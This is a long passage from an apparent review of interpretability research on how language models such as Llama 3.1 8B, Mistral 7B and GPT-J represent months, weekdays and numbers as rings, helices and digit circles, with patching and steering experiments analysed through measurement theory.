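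Each layer of the model first moves information between positions in the text and then passes it through a block of neurons. Just before the block in layer 18, at the last position in the question, swapping the starting month worked 93% of the time and swapping the amount worked 98% of the time. Just after the block, swapping the starting month worked about 80 percentage points less often, but swapping the answer now worked 85% of the time. So the model combines the starting month and the amount into an answer in layer 18. Searches on weekdays and hours gave similar results at the same place.

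### Moving sums between tasks

These searches show where the model adds, but not on what scale. Patching between calendar questions and plain arithmetic gives stronger evidence. Feucht and colleagues patched the model's state for "6+8=" into questions about months, using the subspaces they had found for the two tasks. The model tended to answer "February", whatever the original question was. At layer 18, it gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time in all three calendar tasks. For months, it did so about as often as it answers such questions correctly without patching.

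They also patched in the other direction. When they inserted the state from "six months after August" into an addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. With patches from month problems, the model gave the predicted sum in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and never answered with the name of a month.

This rules out a calculation that takes place only on the ring of months. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, so they are the same point on a ring of twelve, but in these experiments they came out as different numbers. The model had therefore not yet taken the remainder at layer 18. The same patch also shows that when the model got a month question wrong, it had often added correctly and then failed to find the month. The patch revealed the correct sum in 63% of interventions on these questions, such as 30 for "twenty months after October".

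Nobody had fitted a subspace to make arithmetic problems produce months, so a flexible search is a less likely explanation for these results than for those of swaps within one task. The weekday results are less convincing. Patches from weekdays into addition gave sums that were consistently four too high, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. Feucht and colleagues used that shift to predict the results of patching in the other direction, and it worked reasonably well. In a later experiment, though, they got the best results by counting Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. They say they don't understand how the model numbers the days.

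### The +100 echo

Some answers were 100 too high. When the patched-in sum was 14, for example, the model's probability for 114 also rose, and 114 sometimes became the top answer. Feucht and colleagues call this an echo. They suggest that the model never needs the hundreds digit for calendar questions because the sums are always small.

The way the model stores sums fits this explanation. Feucht and colleagues fitted probes to ordinary addition problems and found that the sum n lies on several circles, at the angle 2πn/T on a circle with period T. They could reliably recover the periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The same probes also found the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 in questions about months, weekdays and hours, although none of these periods matches the length of the calendar cycle involved.

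All six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 occupy the same place on every circle. The circles determine the sum only up to multiples of 100, and in ordinary addition the hundreds digit must come from somewhere else. The intermediate sum therefore lies on a loop, as the months do, but this loop has 100 steps instead of twelve. The largest sum in the month questions is 36, so these sums cover only part of the loop.

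The three short periods (2, 5 and 10) together repeat every ten steps, so a model using only those would confuse 4 with 14, and hence April with February. The longer periods, or something not yet identified, must separate them. Feucht and colleagues found some role for periods 20 and 50 in the month sums, but in the weekday sums they found mainly 2, 5 and 10, even though those sums go up to 21.

### Twenty-eight neurons

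Much of the addition depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer 18 block. Feucht and colleagues chose the neurons whose output lay largely in the subspace for the answers to ordinary sums, using a cut-off set by eye. Applying the same cut-off to the calendar tasks gave 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28.

Setting the 28 neurons to zero cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, and accuracy on month sums with amounts up to twelve from 81% to 37%. Setting all the remaining neurons in the block to zero left addition at 86% and months at 78%. The 37% is still far above the 8% that guessing would give, so some other part of the model must also help with months. These experiments don't identify that part.

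The neurons fall into groups, one for each period. Every neuron in this block multiplies two readings of its input, an operation needed for adding angles. In one neuron with period 5, for example, one reading responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after dividing by 5. When both are true, the product is large and the sum also leaves a remainder of 1. Each group's outputs add up like arrows, and the combined arrow points to the sum's place on that group's circle. For "four hours after 18:00", the arrow for period 10 points to 2, the last digit of 22.

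The two neurons with period 2 register whether the sum is odd or even. When Feucht and colleagues switched off only these two, probability moved from the right answer to the numbers on either side of it. Consecutive numbers are on opposite sides of the circle with period 2, so this circle separates 13 and 14, which are close together on the circles with longer periods. The extra circles in Nanda and colleagues' network also separate numbers that are close together on another circle.

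Feucht and colleagues then steered the model by changing a sum's angle on these circles. "Four months after March" gives 7, so moving the angles to those for 6 should change the answer from July to June. On average this worked, even though the probes had been fitted only to ordinary addition. But results varied between questions, with steering working well for "seven months after January" and mostly failing for "three months after January". They also had to push the points to ten times their normal distance from the centre, which creates activations unlike any that the model produces by itself. The experiment shows that the angles can control the answer, but it is weaker evidence than the patches, which used states from real questions.

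The answer does eventually appear on its own ring. At the last position in the question, probes could not reliably find a ring for the resulting month, weekday or hour until layers 22 to 25, well after the model had finished the addition.

### Why moving a point on the ring still changes the answer

In the patching experiments by Engels and colleagues, moving a point around the ring changed the answer. This is consistent with the findings of Feucht and colleagues, because the patches acted at the word for the month, before the model copies the month to the end of the question. In Llama 3.1 8B, the addition happens only after that copying, in layer 18.

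The later layers might use the ring only to identify the month and then add that month's number (8 for August, 9 for September), or they might turn the point through the required angle. Moving the point from August to September would move the answer forward by one month in either case, so moves between named months can't show which explanation is right. The patches between tasks distinguish the two because the model treats sums of 3 and 15 differently.

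The ring of months in Llama 3.1 8B affects the answer, but the model doesn't seem to do the addition there. The ring has the right shape for cyclic addition, and a researcher could use it to do calendar sums correctly. That doesn't meet Gallistel and King's standard, which requires the system's own operations to rely on the matching structure. For these questions, the ring could work just as well with the months in alphabetical order, provided the later layers could still look up each month's number.

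One model is enough to show that months can form a ring without the model adding on that ring, but not that no language model adds this way. Feucht and colleagues say that they can't assume the mechanism exists in other models, though there are signs that its components do. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) found a circle of ten places for each digit in both Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and moving a digit five places round its circle often changed the number accordingly. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) describes clock-like addition of ordinary numbers in three language models. But a model could have the same circles and handle months differently.

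The type of question may matter too. Feucht and colleagues asked only about moving forward by a given amount, not about moving backward or the number of months between July and September. They also did not investigate how the model turns 14 into February.

For the small networks, the geometry supports addition modulo p but not neighbour order, and removing the circles shows that the networks depend on them to add. For the months in Llama 3.1 8B, the geometry supports at least cyclic order, but the interventions on addition require only a nominal scale, where the ring only identifies the month. The intermediate sum has a different scale, which preserves addition modulo 100. These conclusions about scale come from applying measurement theory to the experiments, not from the papers.

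## Whether the weekday ring has values between the days

In a language model's ring of weekdays, the point halfway between Monday and Tuesday might stand for midnight, or for nothing if the ring records only which of the seven days a text mentions. The seven days' activations look the same either way, and a curve fitted through them only interpolates between them. A ring can form with nothing between its points, since Karkada and colleagues needed only a table of twelve words for their proof about the ring of months.

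The names of the days are a *discrete* cyclic variable, with a fixed number of values, whereas a *continuous* one, such as wind direction, has further values between any two. Time is continuous, but "Monday" names a whole 24 hours that end when Tuesday begins, so there is no day between them. If the arc from Monday to Tuesday represents anything, the most likely candidates are the time of day and uncertainty about which day it is.

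### Early and late Mondays

Engels and colleagues noticed that the days sat at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between neighbours. To test whether Mistral 7B could represent values between the days, they wrote phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" for all seven days and plotted the layer 30 activations in the plane where the days vary most. The early versions lay towards the previous day and the late versions towards the next, and "morning" and "evening" had a similar effect. They concluded that the model can place intermediate quantities in the expected places on the circle.

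The shifts are in the expected direction, but Engels and colleagues published only plots, without giving the shifts' sizes, and did not test phrases unrelated to time. A shift towards Tuesday could be far too small to mean "late on Monday", or adding any words might cause a similar shift.

The autoencoder plots for Mistral also show the word "weekend" on the arc between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" on the arc between December and January. But a weekend consists of both days and is not a moment between them. A word that often occurs near both "Saturday" and "Sunday" would probably end up there anyway, for the same statistical reasons that produce the ring.

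### Smooth steering near the output

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence for a continuous ring in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, although they were mainly interested in better ways of steering. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and recorded the activation at layer 28 of 32, at the last position before the answer. They averaged the activations for all questions with the same correct answer, which gave them seven points. They then fitted a closed *cubic spline* to these points, a smooth curve that passes exactly through each one.

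They did the same for the model's outputs. Each output was a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other words. To compare two lists p and q, they used the Hellinger distance,

d(p, q) = √(½ Σ(√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²),

which is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists that don't overlap. The outputs also formed a loop, because the model gives most of the leftover probability to the neighbouring days. Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. When they measured the activations in straight lines instead, the correlations fell to 0.89 and 0.53. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore call the two curves approximately isometric.

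Much of this agreement comes from measuring along the curves. Suppose the model always gives 90% probability to the right day and 5% to each neighbour. The Hellinger distances between days one, two and three steps apart are then 0.76, 0.97 and 1.00, so the output for Monday differs from Wednesday's almost as much as from Thursday's. Distance along a curve, however, grows with every step because the lengths add up. Distances along any two loops that pass through seven roughly evenly spaced points in the same order will therefore correlate strongly, whether or not the model has states between the points. Wurgaft and colleagues also added four interpolated points between each of the 21 pairs of days before computing the weekday correlation, giving 84 interpolated points and seven real averages.

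The steering experiments add causal evidence. Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activation along the curve from each day to every other day, stopping at 50 points on the way, and averaged the outputs over 16 questions. Between Monday and Thursday, the probability passed smoothly through Tuesday and Wednesday. On a straight line between the same two points, the probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the middle the model sometimes favoured words that are not days. They also ran the experiment in reverse, searching for activations that would make the output follow its own curve. The path they found was closer to the curve through the activations than a straight line was, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42.

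So steering along the curve works better than steering along the straight line, though the comparison slightly favors the curve because steering along it changed only 64 dimensions of the activation, while straight-line steering replaced all of them. But the curve passes through the real averages for Tuesday and Wednesday, and at those points the experiment is an ordinary patch, which should produce those answers. Between them the output is a mixture of the two days, as it would be if the model were unsure which was correct. The backward search has the same limitation, because its targets between the days are also interpolated mixtures.

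Goodfire's summary of this work, *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, describes both the activations and the outputs as seven clusters with a path fitted through them. Smooth steering can show more with a quantity like temperature than with weekdays, because a point between two temperatures can have its own right answer. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports smooth and predictable changes when a model describes temperatures in words or names colours from their numerical codes.

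### Steps when steering starts early

Gupta and colleagues built the same kind of curve but steered much earlier in the model. They used ordinary sentences, such as "On Monday, she missed her train", built from 20 templates and all seven days. They changed the activation at the day's name in layer 2 and observed the effect at the full stop in layer 28. Wurgaft and colleagues' questions might have forced a choice between seven answers, since day names receive 74% of the probability in those questions, compared with 2% in Gupta and colleagues' sentences.

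If a is the activation in a given sentence, c the average for that sentence's day, and σ(u) the point at position u on the curve, they replaced a with

a + σ(u) − c.

This changes the day and keeps whatever else the activation holds about the sentence. They then moved u around the ring in equal steps.

Near each day, a step hardly changed the output probabilities or the activation in layer 28, while between the days both changed quickly. Gupta and colleagues also computed the *Jacobian*, a table of how much a slight change to each number in the earlier activation changes each number in the later one. The overall size of its entries measures sensitivity across all directions. They mapped this sensitivity on, inside and outside the ring, and found seven regions where it was low, one for each day. The regions stretch inwards and outwards from the ring like spokes.

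The table below gives the sensitivity between the days divided by the sensitivity at the days.

| Model | Changes along the ring | Changes in all directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.71 | 1.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.68 | 1.30 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.34 | 1.01 |

The contrast along the ring is large in two of the three models. The spokes are much fainter, with a difference of 12% in Llama and almost none in GPT-2 XL.

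Gupta and colleagues looked for low sensitivity because earlier research had linked it to activations that occur naturally. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took pairs of texts that differed only in the last word and gradually turned the first text's activation into the second's. When the last word of "The house at the end of the street was very" changed to "in", the output of a small model stayed almost constant, jumped, and then stayed almost constant again. When "a cloud of mist" changed to "a cloud of dust", the output changed steadily. Networks with random weights showed no plateaus, and training made the jumps sharper. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that artificial activations assembled from an autoencoder's directions lack the plateaus that surround real ones.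 If the model often produced states between Monday and Tuesday, one might therefore expect a plateau there too.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether low sensitivity reliably identifies natural states. Sensitivity also depends on the direction of the change. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) pushed activations in directions that stand for a concept, such as wealth or gender, and in mixtures of two such directions, and found that the mixtures had less effect. Their fitted formula for wealth and gender in Gemma 2 9B implies that an even mixture of two directions that are equally effective alone needs a push about 6% larger to have the same effect. They interpret this as error correction, in which the network suppresses small disturbances but preserves the concepts it uses. If so, a plateau around Monday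 may show how later layers treat small departures from Monday, rather than which activations occur naturally.

The step-like response has a similar limitation. A thermostat switches the heating on or off, but the temperature it responds to is continuous. Later layers could likewise sort a continuous position on the ring into seven days. The steps are therefore good evidence about how the network uses the ring, but weaker evidence about what its earlier layers encode there.

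Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the seven day names in the model's vocabulary cause the pattern by removing all 14 weekday tokens (each name with and without a leading space) from the output probabilities. The response became much weaker but still had seven peaks, and randomly chosen words showed the same rhythm. So the day names strengthen the pattern but don't fully explain it.

It is harder to rule out that the high sensitivity comes from the spline. If natural states exist between Monday and Tuesday, they may lie on a different path from the spline's. Gupta and colleagues answer that a sensitivity produced by the spline would still matter to anyone who interprets fitted curves. That's a fair warning, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that the network has only seven states.

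### Why early and late steering disagree

Both results can be correct, because successive layers can sharpen a difference. For example, if 0 stands for Monday, 1 stands for Tuesday, and every layer turns a position x between them into 3x² − 2x³, an activation that starts at 0.3 moves to 0.22 after one layer and to 0.005 after four. One that starts at 0.7 reaches 0.995 after four. The output varies smoothly with the starting position after one layer, but after four it is nearly a step function.

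Real layers are more complicated, but the measurements fit this picture. When Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 2 and followed the effect through the network, the contrast between the days and the arcs between them grew from layer to layer. At layer 28, few layers remain to sharpen that contrast, so a mixture of two activations produces a mixture of two answers.

They repeated the experiment on the questions Wurgaft and colleagues had used. Steering at the day's name in layer 2 again produced steps, while steering at the end of the question in layer 28 produced a smooth change. These two tests differ in more than depth, because the ring represents the starting day at the day's name and the answer at the end of the question. Steering at the day's name produced the intended answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14 and never from layer 22 onward. Steering at the end of the question had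 no effect until layer 18, where Feucht and colleagues found that Llama does its calendar sums.

The smooth ring in layer 28 therefore represents the answers the model is about to give. Moving along the ring changes the relative odds of two answers, but reveals little about how the model represents a Monday it has just read about.

### Looking for inputs that fall between the days

A more direct test is to give the model texts that should produce states between two days. Gupta and colleagues first varied the time of day, using sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}." with 22 different hours. The activations at the day's name varied strongly with the hour, but 99.8% of that variation lay outside the plane of the ring. The main direction for clock time was at an angle of 88 degrees to the plane.

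They did find the small shifts that Engels and colleagues had seen, with early hours shifted towards the previous day and late hours towards the next. The largest shift was 6.3 degrees. Neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, so if the angle changed steadily through the week, midnight would be about 26 degrees from midday. The observed shifts are at most a quarter of that. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

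A small shift could still matter if later layers used it. To check, Gupta and colleagues wrote sentences that stop just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", and calculated the average hour the model predicted. They chose twelve sentence openings for which the model did not already strongly favour one hour. Moving the day's activation up to halfway towards the next or previous day changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. They then moved the activation by the same amount in the direction that separates late from early hours, excluding any part along the ring. This moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on the sign of the change. The second result shows that the test can detect an effect, and that the model represents the time of day in a usable form outside the ring.

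To express uncertainty between two days, they used sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." They varied the wording in five stages, from certainty about one day to certainty about the other, and read the activation at the final full stop. If uncertainty lay along the ring, the activation for an even split between two days would fall halfway along the arc between them.

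This would be an awkward code for days further apart. The average of the points for Monday and Wednesday lies in the direction of Tuesday from the ring's center, at about 62% of the radius. If a model averaged the two days, "Monday or Wednesday" would be hard to distinguish from a weak "Tuesday".

In Llama, by contrast, the activations moved towards the centre of the ring as the wording became less certain, and stayed close to the direction of one of the two days. At an even split they were 21 to 27% closer to the centre than at certainty. For days two apart, their average angle from the nearer day was about a fifth of a day's step in both cases. Five other ways of expressing uncertainty gave the same pattern. Averaging over all sentences would have been misleading here, because the average of two clusters near different days lies between them even if no activation does.

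The result is clear only for days two or three steps apart, where the activations form two separate clusters. For neighbouring days, the clusters overlap too much to separate cleanly, so the test is least decisive for the arcs between one day and the next, which are the ones in question.

Wurgaft and colleagues found a related result in a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. They asked it to add as many as 20 days, and it was less certain when it added more. When they grouped the activations by the number of days added, the weekdays formed several rings, stacked into a curved cylinder. Steering around any of the first three rings still led through the weekdays in order, but the model was less certain on each successive ring. Here too, a change in certainty corresponded to a move from one ring to another, not to a position between two days.

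In the last test, Gupta and colleagues searched web text in case something other than time or uncertainty fills the arcs. They collected 49,678 excerpts, each 16 tokens (words or parts of words) long and ending in the name of a day. They used a third of the excerpts to find the plane of the ring and the rest for the test. The arcs looked well populated at first, because activations for the same day typically lay 0.65 ring radii from their centre and neighbouring days are only 0.90 radii apart.

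To find out what caused this spread, they replaced the day at the end of each excerpt with each of the other six, then subtracted the average of the seven activations from each one. The spread fell to 0.23 radii, and the points formed seven clusters. So the preceding text mostly shifts the whole ring without turning it. The subtraction would not have hidden a turn, because turning seven evenly spaced points around their center doesn't move their average.

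But many excerpts of natural text offer no chance to observe a turn, because these models read from left to right and English often puts the time after the day. In "Monday night", the activation at "Monday" can't depend on "night". The sentences with clock times avoid this problem because they give the hour first. They are therefore better evidence on time of day, while the web text is more useful for finding possibilities that nobody had thought to test.

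### A scale with seven values

The evidence against a continuous ring is stronger than the evidence for one, because the smooth results come from a part of the network where almost anything would look smooth, and the time-of-day test had a working positive control. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the weekdays behave like seven separate states arranged in a circle. They add that the circular arrangement is neither spurious nor meaningless, and that weekdays may be especially likely to look discrete because there are only seven of them. A variable such as hue, which does take values in between, could give a different result.

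A scale with only seven values can be complete, because neither cyclic order nor equal steps require a value between Monday and Tuesday. Such a scale differs from a continuous one in how its steps can be halved. A half of a step is a step that produces it when taken twice, and on a continuous circle every step has exactly two halves. For the step from Monday to Tuesday, they are half a day and four days, since four days after Monday is Friday and four days after Friday is Tuesday. The week of seven names has only the four-day half. Among the twelve months, a one-month step has no half, while a two-month step has two (one month and seven months). An experiment that found a working half-day step would therefore be evidence of a continuous scale. Steering halfway to the next day was close to such an experiment, and the predicted hour did not change.

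The geometry supports a cyclic order of seven discrete values with roughly equal steps, but the empty arcs between the days count against a continuous scale of time. Gupta and colleagues do not discuss types of scale, so this conclusion comes from applying measurement theory to their results. The interventions show that later layers distinguish the seven days by their positions around the ring, but they provide no evidence of values between the days.

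## The number helix

Numbers don't repeat the way weekdays and months do, so a line could represent them all but a single circle could not. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, by Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark, reports that three language models combine a line with circles. As a number grows, its activation moves steadily in one direction while going around several circles, like someone climbing a spiral staircase. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this shape a generalized helix.

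Kantamneni and Tegmark tested Llama 3.1 8B and two older models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama got 98.0% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia 77.2%. In all three models, each number in this range is one token, so it has a single activation to study at each layer.

### Fitting the helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark first ran GPT-J on the numbers from 0 to 360 and treated each coordinate of the activation as a signal that varies with the number. A Fourier transform splits such a signal into waves, and the strongest fast waves repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. There was also a linear trend. From 0 to 99, the first principal component rose roughly in proportion to the number. They therefore modelled the activation for the number a as

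h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)].

The list contains the number itself, plus a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The sine with period 2 is zero for every whole number, so only eight of the nine entries vary. The researchers included period 100 because its wave was strong and because people write numbers in base 10. The matrix C turns the list into an activation. To find C, they reduced the activations to 100 principal components, fitted C by linear regression, and mapped the result back to the full space.

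Fitting eight useful functions to a hundred numbers leaves much less freedom than fitting them to seven weekdays. The results hardly changed when Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the numbers before fitting, the fitted states had no useful effect on the model.

To measure that effect, they took a sum such as 20 + 7, replaced the activation for 20 with the helix's prediction for, say, 50, and recorded how much the score of 57 rose. They compared the helix with the real activation for 50, its first nine principal components, the circles alone, and a ninth-degree polynomial. They also tried five other tasks. The table shows each replacement's largest effect at any layer of GPT-J, as a percentage of the real activation's largest effect.

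| Task | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| remainder of a ÷ 2 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| x, if x − a = 0 | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

The helix does well on addition and subtraction, recovering 86% and 95% of the real activation's effect. It trails the principal components on division, multiplication and the equation, and Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that numbers may have further structure that the helix misses. The equation is the most informative of the three failures because its answer is a, so the model only has to identify a number in the prompt, yet the helix recovers just 68% of the effect.

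The linear term adds little to the circles. On addition problems, it raises the effect from 82% to 86%. One reason is that between 0 and 99, the number has a correlation of about −0.78 with the sine of period 100, so the largest circle can capture much of the linear trend. These patches are therefore good evidence for the circles but weak evidence for a separate linear term.

The helix also covers only numbers below 100. Over the full range from 0 to 360, GPT-J's first principal component jumps at 100, and Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that three-digit numbers occupy a different space. Written numbers gain a digit at 100, but the quantity increases by one, as it does at every other step.

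### What each part preserves

The parts of the helix support different scales. The line puts numbers in order, and if its steps are equal, it also preserves differences. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to the first 50 principal components with an R² of 0.997. Since the numbers from 0 to 99 have a standard deviation of about 29, the remaining 0.3% of the variance corresponds to a typical error of about 1.6, which is too large for exact arithmetic. When they added numbers by adding positions on this line, fewer than 20% of sums below 100 were correct, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself. Whether the steps are equal is also disputed, since the probes in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) recover the logarithm of a number.

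The circle with period 2 shows only whether a number is odd or even. The one with period 5 gives the remainder after dividing by 5, and the one with period 10 gives the last digit. The circle with period 100 gives the last two digits, which determine the number's position on the other three circles. But neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, compared with 36 degrees on the circle with period 10, so the circles with shorter periods help locate the number more precisely.

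Together the circles determine a number only up to a multiple of 100, like the sums that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama, so the line or a separate code has to supply the hundreds. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes an artificial number code that similarly combines circles, whose periods are powers of ten, with a term for the logarithm of the number's size and another for its sign.

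### Distances on a helix

A simplified helix shows what happens to distances. Take one circle of radius 1 with period 10, and let the line rise by 0.1 for each number. The number n then sits at

(0.1n, cos 36°n, sin 36°n),

and two numbers that differ by d are at a squared distance of

0.01d² + 2 − 2 cos(36°d).

| Difference | 1 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 0.39 | 1.42 | 4.25 | 1.19 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

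So 0 is closer to 10 than to 2 or 5 in activation space, even though 10 is further from it in value. But the formula depends only on d, so equal differences give equal distances, and 37 is as far from 47 as 0 is from 10. The simplified helix therefore passes the test that each separation has a single distance, but fails the test that distance grows with separation.

Whether 5 or 10 is closer to 0 also depends on the metric. If the line rises by 1 per integer instead of 0.1, the squared distance from 0 is 29 for 5 and 100 for 10, so 5 is closer, as expected. A linear change of coordinates turns one helix into the other, and the next layer can compensate for that change, as it can for the stretched ring of months.

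In GPT-J, distances between numbers rise and fall with a period of 10, on top of a general increase that slows for large differences. The model's mistakes have the same period. When GPT-J answered a sum with a wrong number, that number was ten too low in 45.7% of cases and ten too high in 27.9%. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspected a failure to carry, but answers that were ten too low were no more likely than other errors to come from sums that required a carry. They found that the model's final scores for possible answers also rise and fall with a period of 10, so an answer that is off by ten scores almost as well as the right one. The closeness of numbers ten apart therefore appears in the model's answers as well as in the metric.

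### Adding and doubling

Adding k on the simplified helix means turning the circle by 36k degrees and moving 0.1k along the line. This rigid movement is the same from every starting number, so it is a step operator. The same is true on the full helix, where each circle turns by its own angle. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that all three models add using the clock method, although the evidence was weaker for Llama.

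Doubling, by contrast, reduces some distances and increases others. It takes the pair 0 and 5 to 0 and 10, which reduces their squared distance from 4.25 to 1, but it takes 0 and 10 to 0 and 20, which increases their squared distance from 1 to 4. A rigid movement would leave both distances unchanged, and enlarging the whole helix would increase both by the same factor.

The full helix already encodes the last digit of 2n, because the position of 2n on the circle with period 10 is the same as the position of n on the circle with period 5. But finding the position of 2n on the circle with period 100 would require a circle with period 50, which this helix doesn't have. So no linear map can turn the full helix representation of n into that of 2n.

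This may not explain the poor result for a × 1.5. The patch supplied only the number a, and the layers after it are nonlinear, so they could have carried out the multiplication in some other way. The helix also did badly on the equation, which involves no multiplication.

### Why a ratio scale may be the wrong target

A ratio scale is not quite the right standard for judging a representation of whole numbers, even though lengths have a ratio scale and numbers can be added like lengths.

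Suppose we label a pile of pebbles with five times the number of pebbles in it. Piles of 3 and 4 get the labels 15 and 20, and the combined pile gets 35, so addition still works. Up to this point, pebbles are like rods. But counting also fixes the unit, because a single pebble has to get the number 1. If M is a labelling that preserves addition, then

M(n) = M(1) + M(1) + … + M(1) = n × M(1) = n.

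No freedom is left. The only admissible transformation leaves every number as it is, which makes the scale absolute.

On a ratio scale, "14 is twice 7" is meaningful but "7 is odd" and "14 ends in a 4" are not, because doubling every value would make them false. Yet a model needs facts about parity and last digits to write out the answer to a sum. The helix encodes these facts on its circles, but no simple movement on it corresponds to doubling. Someone who tested only for ratios could conclude that the helix represents numbers poorly, even if it determined every number exactly.

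In activation space, an absolute scale means that the state for 0 and the operator for adding 1 determine the states for all other numbers. One can test this by predicting the states of numbers left out of the fit.

### The same waves in many models

Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, ran a test of this kind on the numbers from 0 to 999. They studied *embeddings*, the fixed vectors a model starts with when it processes each token. A model has only one embedding for each number, so the probes were tested on numbers absent from their training data. In almost every model, a probe built from sines and cosines identified these numbers with near-perfect accuracy. It consistently did better than linear, logarithmic and binary probes, and its accuracy fell to zero when the embeddings were shuffled.

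This is the best published evidence that the geometry identifies individual numbers, since a probe with an arbitrary label for each number could not identify a number left out of its training data. It also covers three-digit numbers, so the break at 100 in GPT-J doesn't mean that waves in other models stop there.

The exception was OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings barely show the wave pattern. It still got only 0.05% of additions wrong, so a model can add accurately without this pattern in its embeddings. OLMo might form the pattern in later layers. In Llama 3 1B, the probe misread four numbers: 0, 4, 977 and 999. When Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted those four embeddings to fit the pattern, errors on additions involving them fell from 17.6% to 13.0%.

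Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared eight models in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* and found that they all shared the same 63 strongest frequencies. When a model was about to get a multiplication or division wrong, they also steered its activations towards the wave pattern for the right answer, which corrected up to 30% of the multiplication errors and 42% of the division errors. Because the correction used the known answer, it shows that later layers can read a number from the waves, but not that the waves carry out multiplication. In all six models tested, the same kind of probe identified 11 of the 12 months when each was left out in turn. It always failed on January, apparently because it has a blind spot at zero.

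But strong waves alone prove little. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, and even in a plain list of how often each number occurs in text. They also tested whether a linear probe could read off remainders, using a score where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. A transformer scored 85 for the last digit, which is the remainder after dividing by 10. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored about 0 after training on the same text, although its period-10 wave was stronger. This can happen because the period-10 wave depends on the average state for each last digit. These averages can be far apart even when individual numbers scatter so widely around them that the groups overlap.

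The transformer's score also depended on the divisor. It was 96 for remainders after dividing by 2 and 64 for 5, but close to 0 for 3, 7 and 9. Nothing in arithmetic favours 10 over 9, but we write numbers in base 10. When Fu and colleagues trained networks from scratch on addition in base 15, the probes could recover remainders for 3, 5 and 15 instead. The way people write numbers therefore determines which facts about numbers the circles represent.

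### A circle for each digit

If notation matters this much, models may store digits rather than numbers, as Amit Arnold Levy and Mor Geva argue in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*. They trained a circular probe for each base-10 digit on 1,800 numbers and tested the probes on 200 others. The probes got every digit right for 91% of the numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Probes for most other bases got less than 20% of the numbers right, and a single circular probe with 2,000 positions got less than 1% right.

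Llama 3 8B's errors also looked like digit errors. When it added seven numbers, most wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. When picking the larger of two numbers that differed in one digit, it was wrong 6% of the time if they differed in the units digit, 3% for tens and 8% for hundreds. If it had compared positions on a line, numbers that were hundreds apart should have been the easiest.

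The two accounts differ on scale. A circle for the tens digit puts all the numbers from 30 to 39 in one place. The helix's circle with period 100 spreads them over an arc of about 32 degrees, because adding 1 always turns it by 3.6 degrees. With digit circles, adding 1 to 38 turns only the units circle, but adding 1 to 39 turns both circles. No single linear operator can produce both changes, so digit circles preserve equal steps within each digit but not across the whole number.

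Probe accuracy can't distinguish the two accounts. A probe for the tens digit rounds to the nearest tenth of a circle, so after a suitable rotation it would also get every tens digit right from the helix's circle with period 100. Levy and Geva also intervened by moving a digit halfway round its circle, which should turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number 10 to 15% of the time, against 0.1% for random replacement, and about half of the answers were close to it. But a half turn of the helix's circle adds 50 and drops any extra hundred, which also turns 375 into 325. To distinguish the accounts, one would have to check whether 30 and 39, which have the same tens digit, are at the same point on the circle.

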